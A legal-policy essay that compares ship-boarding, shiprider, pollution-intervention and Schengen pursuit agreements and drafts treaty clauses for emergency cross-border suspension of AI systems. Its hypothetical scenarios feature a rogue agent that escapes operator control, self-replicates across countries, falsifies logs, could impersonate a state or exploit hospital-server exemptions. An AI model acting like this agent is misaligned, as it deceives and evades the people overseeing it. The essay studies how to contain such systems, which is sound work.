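Article 17 of the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking (UNODC, 1988) leaves every decision to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. If State A has reasonable grounds to suspect a State B ship of trafficking, it asks State B to confirm the registration and then to authorize "appropriate measures". State B can permit a boarding, a search and, if the search finds evidence, action against the ship, the cargo and the people on board. The two states can also agree on conditions, including who is responsible if something goes wrong.

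Each party must designate an authority to receive these requests and must respond "expeditiously", but the convention sets no deadline. If nobody answers, State A has no permission and can only follow the ship or let it go.

### When silence counts as permission

U.S. agreements with Liberia and Panama on ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction provide for deemed consent. Liberia signed its agreement on 11 February 2004. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States must ask Liberia about each ship, but if Liberia does not respond within two hours, its silence counts as consent. Panama agreed to the same rule in May 2004.

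The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) gives the requested state four hours to answer, starting when it acknowledges the request. Both governments must acknowledge requests immediately and keep contact points that can answer at any time. Deemed consent applies only when a government has acknowledged a request and then does not answer, so an unread email never starts the four hours. A government that wanted to stall could withhold its acknowledgement, although that would break the agreement.

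A flag state's silence also authorizes less than its express consent can. American officers may board the ship, inspect its papers, question the people on board and search for weapons. If they find any, they need further permission to detain the ship, its cargo or its crew. The flag state keeps the first right to prosecute. It can waive that right orally if it promptly confirms the waiver in writing.

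The agreement is reciprocal, so the Marshall Islands' police could ask to board an American ship and go ahead if the US Coast Guard did not reply within four hours. In practice, the US Navy is far more likely to do the boarding.

Liberia had reasons to accept these terms. The U.S. Naval Institute (2004) pointed out that Washington had played a major role in supporting the 2003 ceasefire in Liberia's civil war, which gave it an opportunity to negotiate that might be hard to repeat elsewhere. Liberia also gave up little by granting permission. Its registry was open to foreign owners, and many of the 1,448 ships listed had no other link to the country. Foreign officers searching a ship in the mid-Atlantic intrude on Liberia much less than they would by searching an office building in Monrovia. A company in Reston, Virginia, managed the registry, and MarineLink, a shipping news site, reported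 that registry representatives helped draft the agreement on Liberia's behalf.

A broader treaty, the *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, made deemed consent optional. Adopted through the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, it covers terrorism at sea and the transport of weapons of mass destruction. By default, no other state may board a ship without the flag state's "express authorization". The flag state can let the requesting state board, send its own officials, board jointly with the requesting state, or refuse.

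A flag state may notify the IMO that its ships may be boarded and searched if it does not answer a request within four hours of acknowledging it. It may also notify the IMO that it authorizes boardings and searches in advance, with no four-hour wait. It can withdraw either notification at any time. The four-hour rule applies only to states that choose it, so critics' objection that it allows boardings without a flag state's authorization is weak.

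The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* lists 54 parties, including the United States, Panama and the Marshall Islands but not Liberia, Russia or China. It records no declaration accepting either form of advance permission. States send these notifications to the IMO, so the database may be missing some. If it is complete, no flag state has given advance permission under the protocol, though several have done so in bilateral agreements with the United States.

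### A host official on the patrol boat

Under a shiprider agreement, an officer of the host state sails on the other state's patrol vessel and gives permission on the spot. In the usual American agreements with Caribbean states, this officer enforces the host's law and can let the crew enter the host's waters to help stop and search a suspect boat.

Liberia has since signed one of these agreements too. The Ministry of Information's *Liberia, U.S. Sign Landmark Shiprider Agreement to Boost Maritime Security* lists illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy among the agreement's targets. Liberia has a much stronger interest in controlling operations in its own waters than in controlling searches of its ships on distant seas, so it makes sense that it wanted an officer present.

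American hunt-forward teams also work beside the host's staff, but an ordinary invitation doesn't let those staff approve a new operation. The agreement gives a shiprider that power, so the patrol doesn't have to find the right ministry at night. However, the officer can give permission for only one state, so if a suspect boat flees into a neighbour's waters, the patrol needs the neighbour's permission.

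### Acting in grave danger

On 18 March 1967 the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground on a reef between the Scilly Isles and Land's End, in south-west England. It was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The ship lay outside British waters, and Britain offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger. The International Law Commission later noted that no state protested.

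Governments then wrote a rule for such accidents. The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), which came into force in 1975, allows a coastal state to take the measures necessary against "grave and imminent danger" to its coast from oil pollution after an accident at sea. According to the IMO, the state must first consult the flag state, the owners of the ship and cargo, and, if there is time, independent experts.

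A coastal state must normally consult the flag state before acting against its ship, but it may proceed even if the flag state objects. Liberia, or any other flag state, accepts this by joining the convention. In cases of extreme urgency, Article III allows the coastal state to act immediately without first notifying or consulting anyone, but it must then promptly report what it did.

This is the broadest power in any of these agreements, and its limits are correspondingly strict. The danger must threaten major harm, and the coastal state's measures must be proportionate to that harm. Article V requires the state to consider how likely the damage is, whether its measures will work and what harm they will do. If it goes beyond what was reasonably necessary, it must pay for the excess damage, and either side can take the dispute to conciliation and then arbitration. The convention does not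 apply to warships or other government ships on non-commercial service.

The flag state gives up much less than a state that agrees by treaty to allow armed intervention on its land. A coastal state gets a right to deal with one damaged ship, usually far from the flag state's population.

### Police at Schengen borders

The Schengen countries have largely abolished border checks between themselves, but under Article 40 of their 1990 implementing convention, police who have a suspect under surveillance must normally get permission before following the suspect into a neighbouring country. If the matter is too urgent to wait for permission and the suspected crime is serious enough, such as murder or drug trafficking, they may cross first. They must then notify the neighbour's authorities immediately, while the surveillance continues, and send a formal request explaining why they could not ask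 earlier.

The officers may cross the border immediately, but they must stop as soon as the neighbour tells them to. They must also stop after five hours if they still have no approval, even if nobody has objected. Silence has the opposite effect under the Marshall Islands agreement, which lets officers board a ship if they have had no reply after four hours.

The difference depends on what the officers may do before they get an answer. Schengen police on surveillance may watch the suspect, but they may not stop, question or arrest anyone, or enter a home. Five hours of watching without approval does little damage, so it is reasonable to let them start without waiting for an answer. Boarding a ship with armed officers is more intrusive, and a warship can follow the ship while it waits for approval.

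Article 41 has separate rules for chasing an escaped prisoner or someone caught committing a serious crime. The pursuing police may continue across a land border if they cannot notify the neighbouring country in time or if its officers cannot reach the scene in time to take over. They must contact that country no later than the moment they cross, and stop if it asks them to. Instead of the five-hour limit, each country declared how far or how long foreign officers may continue, and whether they may hold the fugitive until local police arrive.

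The host state's law applies to visiting officers, and its courts treat crimes by or against them like crimes by or against its own police. If the officers damage someone's car, the host state compensates the owner as if its own police had done it, so the owner does not have to sue a foreign government. The officers' home state then repays the host state in full.

### The arrangements compared

| | UN drug convention (1988) | US–Marshall Islands (2004) | Maritime protocol (2005) | Shiprider agreements | Intervention convention (1969) | Schengen surveillance (1990) |
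|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Reasonable suspicion of drug trafficking | Reasonable suspicion of moving weapons of mass destruction | Reasonable suspicion of a listed offence | Varies; often smuggling or illegal fishing | Grave and imminent danger of oil pollution | Serious crime, and no time to ask first |
| **Who is asked** | Flag state's designated authority | Flag state's maritime authority | Flag state | Host's officer on board | Flag state and others are consulted | Neighbour's designated authority |
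| **Time limit** | None | Four hours from acknowledgement | None, or four hours if the flag state opts in | None needed | None | Five hours from crossing |
| **Effect of silence** | No boarding | Boarding and search allowed | No boarding, unless the flag state opted in | Officer must approve | No veto; immediate action in extreme urgency | Police must stop |
| **Permitted acts** | Whatever the flag state authorizes | Search; detention needs more permission | Search; detention needs more permission | Whatever the officer authorizes | Necessary, proportionate measures | Watching only |
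| **Who keeps jurisdiction** | Settled by agreement | Flag state, unless it waives | Flag state, unless it consents otherwise | Usually the host | Not addressed | Host |
| **Liability** | Can be a condition of permission | Claims under the boarding state's law | Boarding state, if the suspicion was unfounded or the measures excessive | Depends on the agreement | Acting state, for excessive measures | Officers' home state, in the end |

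It is hard to tell how often states use these powers. Most of the treaties require the acting state to report each operation to the other state, but none requires states to publish figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) covers the wider programme that includes the American boarding agreements. Many observers consider the programme a success, but critics predicted from the start that its effectiveness would be hard to measure.

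A flag state's permission does not guarantee a boarding. In May 2011 Belize gave the United States permission to board the M/V Light, a Belize-flagged ship suspected of carrying North Korean missile technology to Myanmar. The captain refused, and the Americans did not force their way aboard. The ship later turned back, so the interception may still have achieved its purpose.

### Medvedyev and the crew of the Winner

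In 2002 French anti-drug police suspected the Winner, a merchant ship registered in Cambodia, of carrying large quantities of drugs. Cambodia had not yet joined the 1988 convention, so France asked for permission through diplomatic channels. Cambodia replied with a note authorizing France to intercept, inspect and take legal action against the ship. The French navy stopped the Winner near the Cape Verde islands and took it to Brest, France, with the crew confined on board. The voyage took thirteen days, as the ECHR Blog's *Shipping News* (2008) recounts.

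France had the flag state's consent, so Cambodia had no complaint about the interception. But crew members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that France had detained them unlawfully. The European Convention on Human Rights applied even on the high seas because France controlled the ship and everyone on it. Article 5 of the Convention requires a legal basis for detention that is clear enough for people to foresee how it might apply to them.

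The crew won in *Medvedyev and Others v. France*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in a final judgment on 29 March 2010. The court found that the note concerned only "the ship Winner" and did not cover the crew's fate clearly enough to be a "clearly defined law" under which France could confine them.

After the first ruling went against it in July 2008, France tried to fill this gap by asking Cambodia in September to explain what the note meant. Cambodia replied within days, but the explanation, which came six years after the original note and which no sailor could have foreseen, did not persuade the Court.

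Seven judges found no violation on this point and explained why in a joint dissent (Costa, Casadevall and colleagues, 2010, in *Case of Medvedyev and Others v. France*). The majority read the note strictly. Permission to take legal action could naturally be read to include the people on board, since only people can be imprisoned for drug trafficking. The majority's reading is still safer for detention, because a prisoner should not have to rely on guesses about what two governments meant.

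The crew first saw a judge thirteen days after their detention began, but the European Court of Human Rights' *Medvedyev and Others v. France* (2010) found no violation of the duty to bring detainees promptly before one. The judges accepted the delay because it was caused by a long voyage, but they did not accept the missing legal basis.

Denmark made a similar distinction when it ratified the 2005 maritime protocol. It declared that authorizing another state to board a Danish ship means only that Denmark will not complain of an infringement of its sovereignty. Danish authorities cannot authorize that state to take legal action on Denmark's behalf, so the boarding state's power over the crew must come from its own law.

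Standing agreements have an advantage here over a hurried diplomatic note. The 2005 protocol and the Marshall Islands agreement both expressly mention searching and questioning people on board, and detaining them with the flag state's permission. These provisions do not replace a proper national law on detention, but they leave less doubt about what the states agreed. In the invented case, State B's permission to isolate a server would give State A's officers no basis for locking the data centre's night staff in an office while the officers worked.

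### Where ships and servers differ

A ship normally flies one flag, so the boarding state knows whom to ask. Under the 2005 protocol, a request should if possible give the ship's name, IMO identification number and port of registry. An AI agent has no registration number, and its operator may have disguised the server's location. State A cannot use the four-hour rules until it knows which government to ask.

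A ship on a bareboat charter is the closest maritime equivalent to a server with several users. The charterer hires the ship without a crew and may temporarily register it in a second country. The agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands avoids conflict between registries by excluding either country's ships when they are chartered into a third country's registry. A takedown agreement that excluded every machine with a foreign customer would cover very little of a commercial data centre.

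A ship is also in only one place at a time. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 60 nautical miles in four hours, and a warship can stay beside it the whole way. In the same four hours, a self-copying agent could start running in several more countries, each with its own four-hour waiting period.

Unlike host states, flag states also have a practical reason to let others act. Liberia cannot quickly send police to a ship in the Pacific. The U.S. Department of State's *Ship Boarding Agreements* lists Mongolia, which has no coast, among the states that have signed such agreements. State B's police can drive to the data centre, so its government may see no reason to treat its silence as consent to the entry of foreign specialists, unless its own staff lack the skills to stop the agent.

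Finally, most boardings are reversible. If the officers find nothing, the ship sails on, and the owner can claim compensation for the delay. This makes it easier for a flag state to accept a boarding it never expressly approved. There are exceptions. A member of the Winner's crew died after French forces opened fire, and Britain could not have undone its bombing of the Torrey Canyon. Cutting a server's connections can be as reversible as a search, but if the agent responds by deleting its weights or a hospital's records, compensation will not restore them.

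## Treaty clauses for emergency suspension of AI systems

In the boarding and border agreements, governments give permission in advance when delay is dangerous, but AI law has nothing comparable. Perez found seven binding stopping requirements among forty instruments. All seven are in national or regional law: the EU AI Act, a California statute, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and a Vietnamese law. Only three provide a way to stop a running system. The EU AI Act gives that power to the company using the system and its human overseers, not to any public authority. Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam lets its authorities require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

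None of the seven covers all three of coordination between the companies involved, preservation of evidence, and restart. Chinese rules issued in April 2026 address part of the problem by requiring a provider that stops a service because of a major security threat to store the records. A treaty on emergency suspension would have to cover all three, as well as the host state's consent.

### Domestic powers behind a treaty promise

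A host government's consent achieves little if its officials cannot make anyone disconnect the machine. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

Their main scenario is a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that investigators can identify. A mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and gives the company falsified logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. If the companies involved refused to help, officials would most likely need a court order to stop the agent. Disconnecting the building from the grid would be an unreliable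 fallback, partly because backup generators may keep it running, as on-site power did in two recent grid disconnections.

Colgan and colleagues considered only domestic American authority, but their finding also matters for treaties. If the United States were the host state, it could consent to a foreign request within minutes and still need a court order to make the data centre's operator cooperate. A treaty should therefore require each government to identify, before it joins, the law that lets its officials order an isolation within the treaty's time limit.

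The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would provide some of that power. According to Perez, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI developers to suspend or shut down a system after a defined incident. But the orders would go to the company operating the technology, not to the data centre. The bill also sets no time limit on the orders and no conditions for restarting the system.

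Legal power to suspend an AI system is also useless without the technical means. Perez analysed recorded AI incidents and found 35 involving autonomous systems in which a stop was possible but nobody had both the authority and the means to carry it out. In 30 of them, the technical means were missing. Governments that join a treaty would have to make data centres install and test a way to isolate individual machines.

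### What the current proposals say about action abroad

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used to train AI and monitor large clusters of chips. Two of its articles concern action inside another state.

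Article X allows inspections of suspected sites. An Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus. The host state must then grant access within 24 hours, and it has a say in choosing the inspectors. This obligation is a form of advance consent, although the host must still let the inspectors in. Twenty-four hours may be soon enough to find a hidden training cluster, which is hard to move, but a self-copying agent could have copied itself to several other countries by then.

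Article XII has no consent clause. It lets any party take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, against a state that is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Parties promise in advance not to retaliate or to treat such actions as aggression, but a state can probably revoke its treaty consent to military force. For action against states outside the agreement, which have made no such promise, the draft relies on self-defence, including pre-emptive self-defence. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

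In their commentary, Scher and colleagues also suggest that the two countries could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, which would be a practical form of advance consent. But those switches would permanently shut off whole clusters, which is far more than is needed to stop one agent on a shared machine.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines when states should relax a limit on AI training and how they should be able to leave the agreement. Finke recommends a five-year term, with withdrawal on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke assumes that the parties cannot switch off one another's AI, and the paper's recommendations include no clause on action inside another state or on host-state consent.

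Governments have proposed even less. In September 2026, Finland, Norway and others issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. As Stanciuc summarises it, the call includes no power to stop a system in another country and no procedure for asking the host.

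According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls building safe AI a "common responsibility". Early warnings would help State B prepare for a request, but State A would still need State B's permission.

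### The trigger and who confirms it

A clause on emergency suspension could define the emergency by its effects, by what the AI system is capable of, or by what the system is doing. An effects test that requires a danger to life, as in the Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol, is too narrow for a self-copying agent. A capability test is too broad, since many systems that could copy themselves will be safely kept in laboratories. It is also easy to evade. Finke points out that nobody has specified capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

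The best test for whether an emergency suspension clause applies is how the AI system behaves. The clause could apply when a system is running on machines without their owners' permission, or when its operator cannot stop it. The system would also have to be causing serious harm, or spreading so fast that serious harm is likely before ordinary legal assistance could work. The definition should exclude anything objectionable only because of the information it publishes, since governments could otherwise use the clause against foreign news sites.

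"Reasonable grounds" is a suitable standard of evidence for temporary isolation, but State A should need much stronger proof for anything irreversible. It should also have at least one source of evidence that the agent could not have altered, such as a victim's records or a network company's traffic data. In the American scenario, the agent's operator would have sworn that nothing was wrong.

State A should not be the only judge of its own evidence. Perez found a similar weakness in national laws, most of which either let the regulated company decide whether a risk justifies stopping or apply only after someone has discovered a breach. A panel of three on-call engineers from states not involved in the incident would be better than a political council, which would be slow and open to vetoes. Two votes would be enough for a decision. The panel would certify only technical facts: which machines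 the agent is on, how it is behaving, and whether the proposed measure would stop it.

State B would not need the panel's certificate to act on its own territory or to give express consent. Only deemed consent would require one, so delays by the panel could not prevent a willing host from acting promptly.

### Which machines, and whom to call

Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent, none of which is certain to stop everything. For example, if the model stops producing output, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. No law in Perez's survey covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. The clause could treat the six places as follows:

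| Where the interruption happens | Who usually controls it | Treatment under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Outside the clause; the provider or its home state can act |
| The agent's access to tools and services | The company using the agent | Outside the clause, for the same reason |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or a cloud provider | Covered |
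| The servers running the model | Model provider | Covered |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Left out until reliable controls exist |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Host state's officers only |

It makes more sense for the clause to cover all commercial hosting than only a list of large data centres. A list would be easier to negotiate, but running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent could use many smaller sites that are not on the list. The clause should exclude military and intelligence systems, as well as data embassies unless the state that owns the data agrees.

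State A's request should cover one data centre but should not depend on a fixed list of machines, which could be out of date within the hour. It could instead describe a file, traffic pattern or other technical signature that identifies the agent. The panel would certify the signature, and State B would automatically see each machine that matched it.

Each party should designate one office with the power to consent to a shutdown, and give it two phone lines and a deputy. The standard request could cover the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues say anyone ordering a shutdown has to answer: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

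The office must also verify that the request is genuine, because a criminal, or the agent itself, might pose as State A and ask State B to disconnect a hospital. Perez recommends authenticating both the command and the sender's authority to give it. Requests should therefore carry an electronic signature, and State B should be able to call back on a number it already has.

### The time limit and the effect of silence

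The cautious option is to treat the host state's silence as refusal, as the UN drug convention does. This protects the host from mistakes made at night, but one official who sleeps through a request can block the takedown. If silence means consent, the takedown can go ahead, but the host may find that it has agreed to something nobody in its government considered.

Two limits would make deemed consent more acceptable. It should authorise only isolation, just as silence under the agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands authorises a search of a ship but not its detention. It should also expire after a few hours, which is long enough to wake State B's senior officials and get their decision.

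The clock should start when State B's system automatically confirms that it has received an authenticated request. If it started only when an official replied, State B could stall by not replying. One hour is a reasonable limit for a machine that State A has already located. A clause might read:

> **Silence.** Each party's system shall automatically acknowledge every authenticated request. If the host state does not answer within 60 minutes of that acknowledgement, and the panel has certified the request, the acting state may disconnect the certified machines from outside networks for up to six hours. It may not enter the premises, read or copy data, or change or delete any program.

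If State B's system is down and sends no acknowledgement, the clock does not start. This is a gap, because the agent may have caused the failure. But if State A could start the clock just by sending a message, State B might lose its chance to refuse without knowing about the request.

### Who acts, and what they may do

State B's own staff should act first. They know the network and answer to State B's courts, and no foreign official has to enter the country or its systems. More governments would probably sign a treaty that stopped there, as the cybercrime conventions do, but it would fail if State B had nobody with the necessary skills or did not answer. The clause should therefore let State A's specialists act if State B invites them, or act remotely if State B does not answer within an hour. If they work on site, an official from State B should accompany them, with the power to approve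 each step.

The permitted measures could depend on how State B gave its permission:

| Measure | If State B is silent | If State B expressly agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting machines from outside networks | Up to six hours | Up to 48 hours |
| Pausing the agent and saving its memory | No | Yes |
| Copying network logs | No | Yes, with a full copy for State B |
| Copying a disk or the model's weights | No | Only with separate permission |
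| Deleting the agent | No | Only after State B has secured the evidence and a review has approved it |
| Cutting power or entering the building | No | State B's officers, with foreign specialists assisting |

State A should not have to hack into the data centre to carry out the first measure. Each data centre could install a control that can only disconnect a single machine. The agent must not be able to reach this control. Engineers could also build it so that State A's command works only with the panel's electronic certificate and after the hour has passed. State B would then not have to trust State A's specialists to stay within their permission, because the control would not let them read files.

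Such a control would attract hackers, who might use it to take companies offline. Requiring both State A's signature and a certificate from the panel would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### Objections by the host state

The parties could agree that State B may not object once the hour has passed. That agreement would probably be binding for a remote isolation. It would also stop a host from protecting an agent that its own intelligence service had launched. But few governments would promise not to object while a foreign state disconnected machines on their territory, and a treaty that few host states joined would be of little use.

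It would be better to let State B object at any time but require it to take over the job:

> **Objection.** The host state may object at any time and in any form, through its designated authority, foreign ministry or head of government. The acting state shall start no new action more than 60 seconds after receiving the objection, and shall give the host state control of any existing block within ten minutes. Within one hour, the host state shall either disconnect the certified machines itself or give the panel its reasons for not doing so.

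An objection would then determine which state acts, but State B would breach the treaty if it left the agent running without giving reasons. The breach might entitle State A to compensation or countermeasures, but not to continue the operation.

### Other states on the same machines

State B cannot consent on State D's behalf. But if State D has joined the treaty, it can agree in advance that briefly isolating a shared commercial machine will not violate its rights. In return, State D should get a warning and a chance to move its programs. State A would send its request to States B and D at the same time.

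To do this, State A has to know that State D's ministry uses the machine. A data centre could keep a register of machines that run government, medical or emergency services. A full copy would help any attacker, so the data centre should keep the register private and give only limited answers. For example, State A could ask about one machine and learn that it serves a ministry of State D, but not what the ministry does there.

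State B's silence should never authorise the isolation of a machine that runs medical or emergency services. An AI agent might exploit this rule by moving to a hospital's server, and State A would then need State B's express consent to isolate it. That is a serious weakness, but accidentally disconnecting a hospital would be worse.

If copies are running in several countries, State A can send every host the same request, but each host should answer for itself. Deemed consent would improve the odds that all 12 hosts in the earlier calculation agree in time, because a late answer would no longer block the operation.

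### Evidence, review and restart

Isolation is the best first step for preserving evidence because it keeps the machine on and its memory intact. Cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs. Isolation is not the best first step if the agent erases itself when it loses its connection, so State A should say in its request whether it has seen any sign of this.

State B should keep the original evidence. It is harder to decide whether State A should get a copy of the agent's weights. State A may need the weights to find other copies of the agent, but they may have been stolen from a company, and every extra copy gives the agent another chance to escape. The two governments could make one encrypted copy and each hold half of the key.

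Even with State B's express consent, an isolation should end after 48 hours unless State B renews it on fresh evidence. The American bill offers a model for appeals. Under it, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, while the order stayed in force. For a treaty, five days is too long for an innocent customer whose shop is offline. Other customers on the machine should be able to ask State B to move their programs to a clean machine immediately, without waiting for a decision about the agent.

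State B's cyber agency should decide when to reconnect the machine, after the panel has checked that the agent is gone or securely contained. Restarting the agent is a separate question. Its developer might have a legitimate reason to restart it, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a new safeguard. The developer should have to show what it has changed and restore access in stages.

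### Compensation

If the acting state never had to pay for the losses it caused, it would have little reason to check its evidence. If it had to pay for all of them, even when the isolation was justified, a poorer government might hesitate to report a real emergency.

The 2005 maritime protocol offers a compromise by making the boarding state liable if its suspicion was unfounded or its measures were excessive. The treaty could combine that rule with the Schengen method of payment. State B would compensate an innocent customer promptly, and State A would repay State B if the alarm was false. For a justified isolation, the parties could share the cost through a common fund and try to recover it from whoever released the agent.

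### Obligations that survive withdrawal

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms suit a treaty that tries to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence, but they would be excessive for a clause about disconnecting servers and might discourage states from joining.

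Since State B can object to any operation, a long notice period for withdrawal would give State A little extra protection. Holding both states to their duties over an operation that has already begun matters more. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal does not normally cancel rights and duties already created by carrying out a treaty. These are still worth spelling out, because the review or the compensation claim may not have started when a party leaves.

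There is a useful precedent in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. As Finke notes, a state that is taking part in an armed conflict when its withdrawal would take effect remains bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule could keep a party from leaving in the middle of an emergency:

> **Survival.** A party may withdraw on 30 days' notice. If a request is still open when that period ends, these rules continue to apply to it until the host state closes it or 30 more days pass. Withdrawal does not end any duty to preserve evidence, protect confidential information, take part in a review, restore machines or pay compensation for an operation that began before the withdrawal took effect.

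State B's right to object would survive as well, so it would not be stuck with a foreign operation for those extra 30 days.

### The invented case, hour by hour

Suppose that at midnight the agent is running on four machines in State B's data centre, and the number doubles every two hours until someone isolates them. Suppose also that all the copies stay in that data centre, State A can find them, and isolation works. In the version with the clause, State B's on-call officer sleeps through the request, so that the clause is tested under difficult conditions.

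| Time | Ad hoc consent | Under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 00.00 | State A phones State B's cyber agency. The duty engineer confirms the address but cannot approve an operation. Four machines | State A sends a signed request to State B, State D and the panel. State B's system acknowledges it at 00.05. Four machines |
| 00.35 | State A looks for someone with authority | The panel certifies the request. State D starts moving its ministry's programs |
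| 01.10 | Nobody answers at the foreign ministry. Six machines | The hour ended at 01.05 without an answer. State A disconnects six machines |
| 02.00 | A duty diplomat asks for a written request. Eight machines | No further spread. State A reports what it did |
| 04.00 | State B discovers that the hardware also serves State D, and phones its embassy. 16 machines | No change |
| 06.00 | State D asks for time to move its programs. 32 machines | State B's officials read the report |
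| 07.00 | State B's foreign minister approves an isolation for 48 hours. 45 machines | State B takes over the operation and extends the isolation to 48 hours |
| 08.00 | State A disconnects 64 machines | State B's police are copying the evidence |

The clause keeps the agent off 58 machines. The response would be even faster if the officer woke up, State B agreed at 00.20, and its own staff disconnected the machines by 00.40. The agent would then have reached only about five machines.

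This result depends heavily on how fast the agent spreads. If the number of machines doubled once a day, State A would disconnect about five machines with ad hoc consent and four under the clause, too small a difference to justify a treaty. If it doubled every 20 minutes, the agent would be on about 45 machines by 01.10, so even a one-hour limit would be too slow. The clause helps most with agents that spread within hours. It would not cover copies in countries that had not joined the treaty.

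### A false alarm

Now suppose there is no rogue agent. A logistics company uses software that copies itself to extra machines when orders increase. A criminal has attacked a bank in State A and forged the records so that the attack seems to come from those machines. The bank's records and the network company's data both contain the false address, so State A appears to have two independent sources, and the panel is also deceived.

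If State A needs ad hoc consent, State B's duty engineer has time to phone the logistics company at 3 a.m., learns what the software does, and tells State A to look elsewhere, so nothing goes offline. Under the clause, State A disconnects the machines at 01.10, and they stay offline until State B's staff discover the mistake at 07.10.

Delay has some value because it gives people time to notice errors. Suppose the outage costs the logistics company $40,000 an hour, or $240,000 in total, and every machine that a real agent infects costs its victims $20,000. Acting on a true alarm under the clause would save 58 × $20,000, or $1.16 million. The savings from true alarms would outweigh the losses from false ones if more than about 17 per cent of alarms were true (240,000 ÷ 1,400,000).

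These amounts are illustrative, and the calculation would be very different if the machines ran something more important than a delivery schedule. The calculation also assumes that State B notices the error by morning. The six-hour limit makes that more likely, because someone in State B has to look at the case and decide whether to keep the machines offline.

State A would owe State B the $240,000 State B paid the logistics company. State B should also be able to say publicly that the company did nothing wrong, since customers may otherwise assume it was running a dangerous AI.

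### Abuse, secrecy and states that stay out

Even if a clause gave both states the same rights, powerful states would probably make most of the requests and weaker states would receive them, as with the ship-boarding agreements. State A might also use the clause to disrupt a competitor's system, or warn State B that objecting would have consequences.

The panel and the ban on copying data would make such abuse less rewarding. The parties could also cap the number of requests, as Scher and colleagues do by limiting inspections to 20 a year in each state. If a state made two unfounded requests, the parties could suspend its right to rely on silence. None of these measures would protect a host too frightened to object, but ad hoc consent would be no safer for that host, because State A could obtain it by the same threats with no panel checking the facts.

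Secrecy is harder to deal with, because State A may have to reveal how it detected the agent, perhaps through a spy or an unknown software flaw, to convince the panel. It could show the panel more than it shows State B, but some evidence will be too sensitive to show anyone. In those cases State A could not rely on deemed consent and would have to ask State B to trust it. The clause also has no remedy for a host that launched the agent itself, since any request would warn it, so State A might reasonably decide not to use the clause against a host it suspected.

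The governments that matter most may refuse to join. Stanciuc reported on 22 September that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the September call, which asks for much less than this clause would. The United States can already order its own AI companies to suspend a model worldwide, so it may see little benefit in letting foreigners disconnect machines in Virginia. But it cannot order anyone to switch off a stolen model in Singapore, so the clause could still be useful to it.

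A treaty could start without them. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore signed the call, and an agreement among those six would cover many commercial data centres. The United States built up its ship-boarding network through bilateral agreements, and two governments that already run joint network missions could test the clause in a small agreement of the same kind. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency, which could give the idea a larger forum.

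Some host states will never join, and an agent or its operator may deliberately choose data centres there. The treaty gives State A no permission to act in those states, but State A can still use the standard request to seek ad hoc consent, or ask the data centre to suspend the customer. The parties can also block traffic from the affected machines on their own networks without foreign consent. But that requires cooperation from many companies, and voluntary cooperation is fragile. Antivirus companies, internet registries and others joined forces against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", as Perez recounts.

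Chip exports might eventually provide more leverage. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. The exporting state could argue that it needed no permission to withhold a renewal, because it would be acting within its own territory and the act would be closer to suspending a service than to entering a foreign machine. But switching off a chip would stop everything running on it, including the systems of State D's ministry. Governments that feared this would have a strong reason to buy chips elsewhere.
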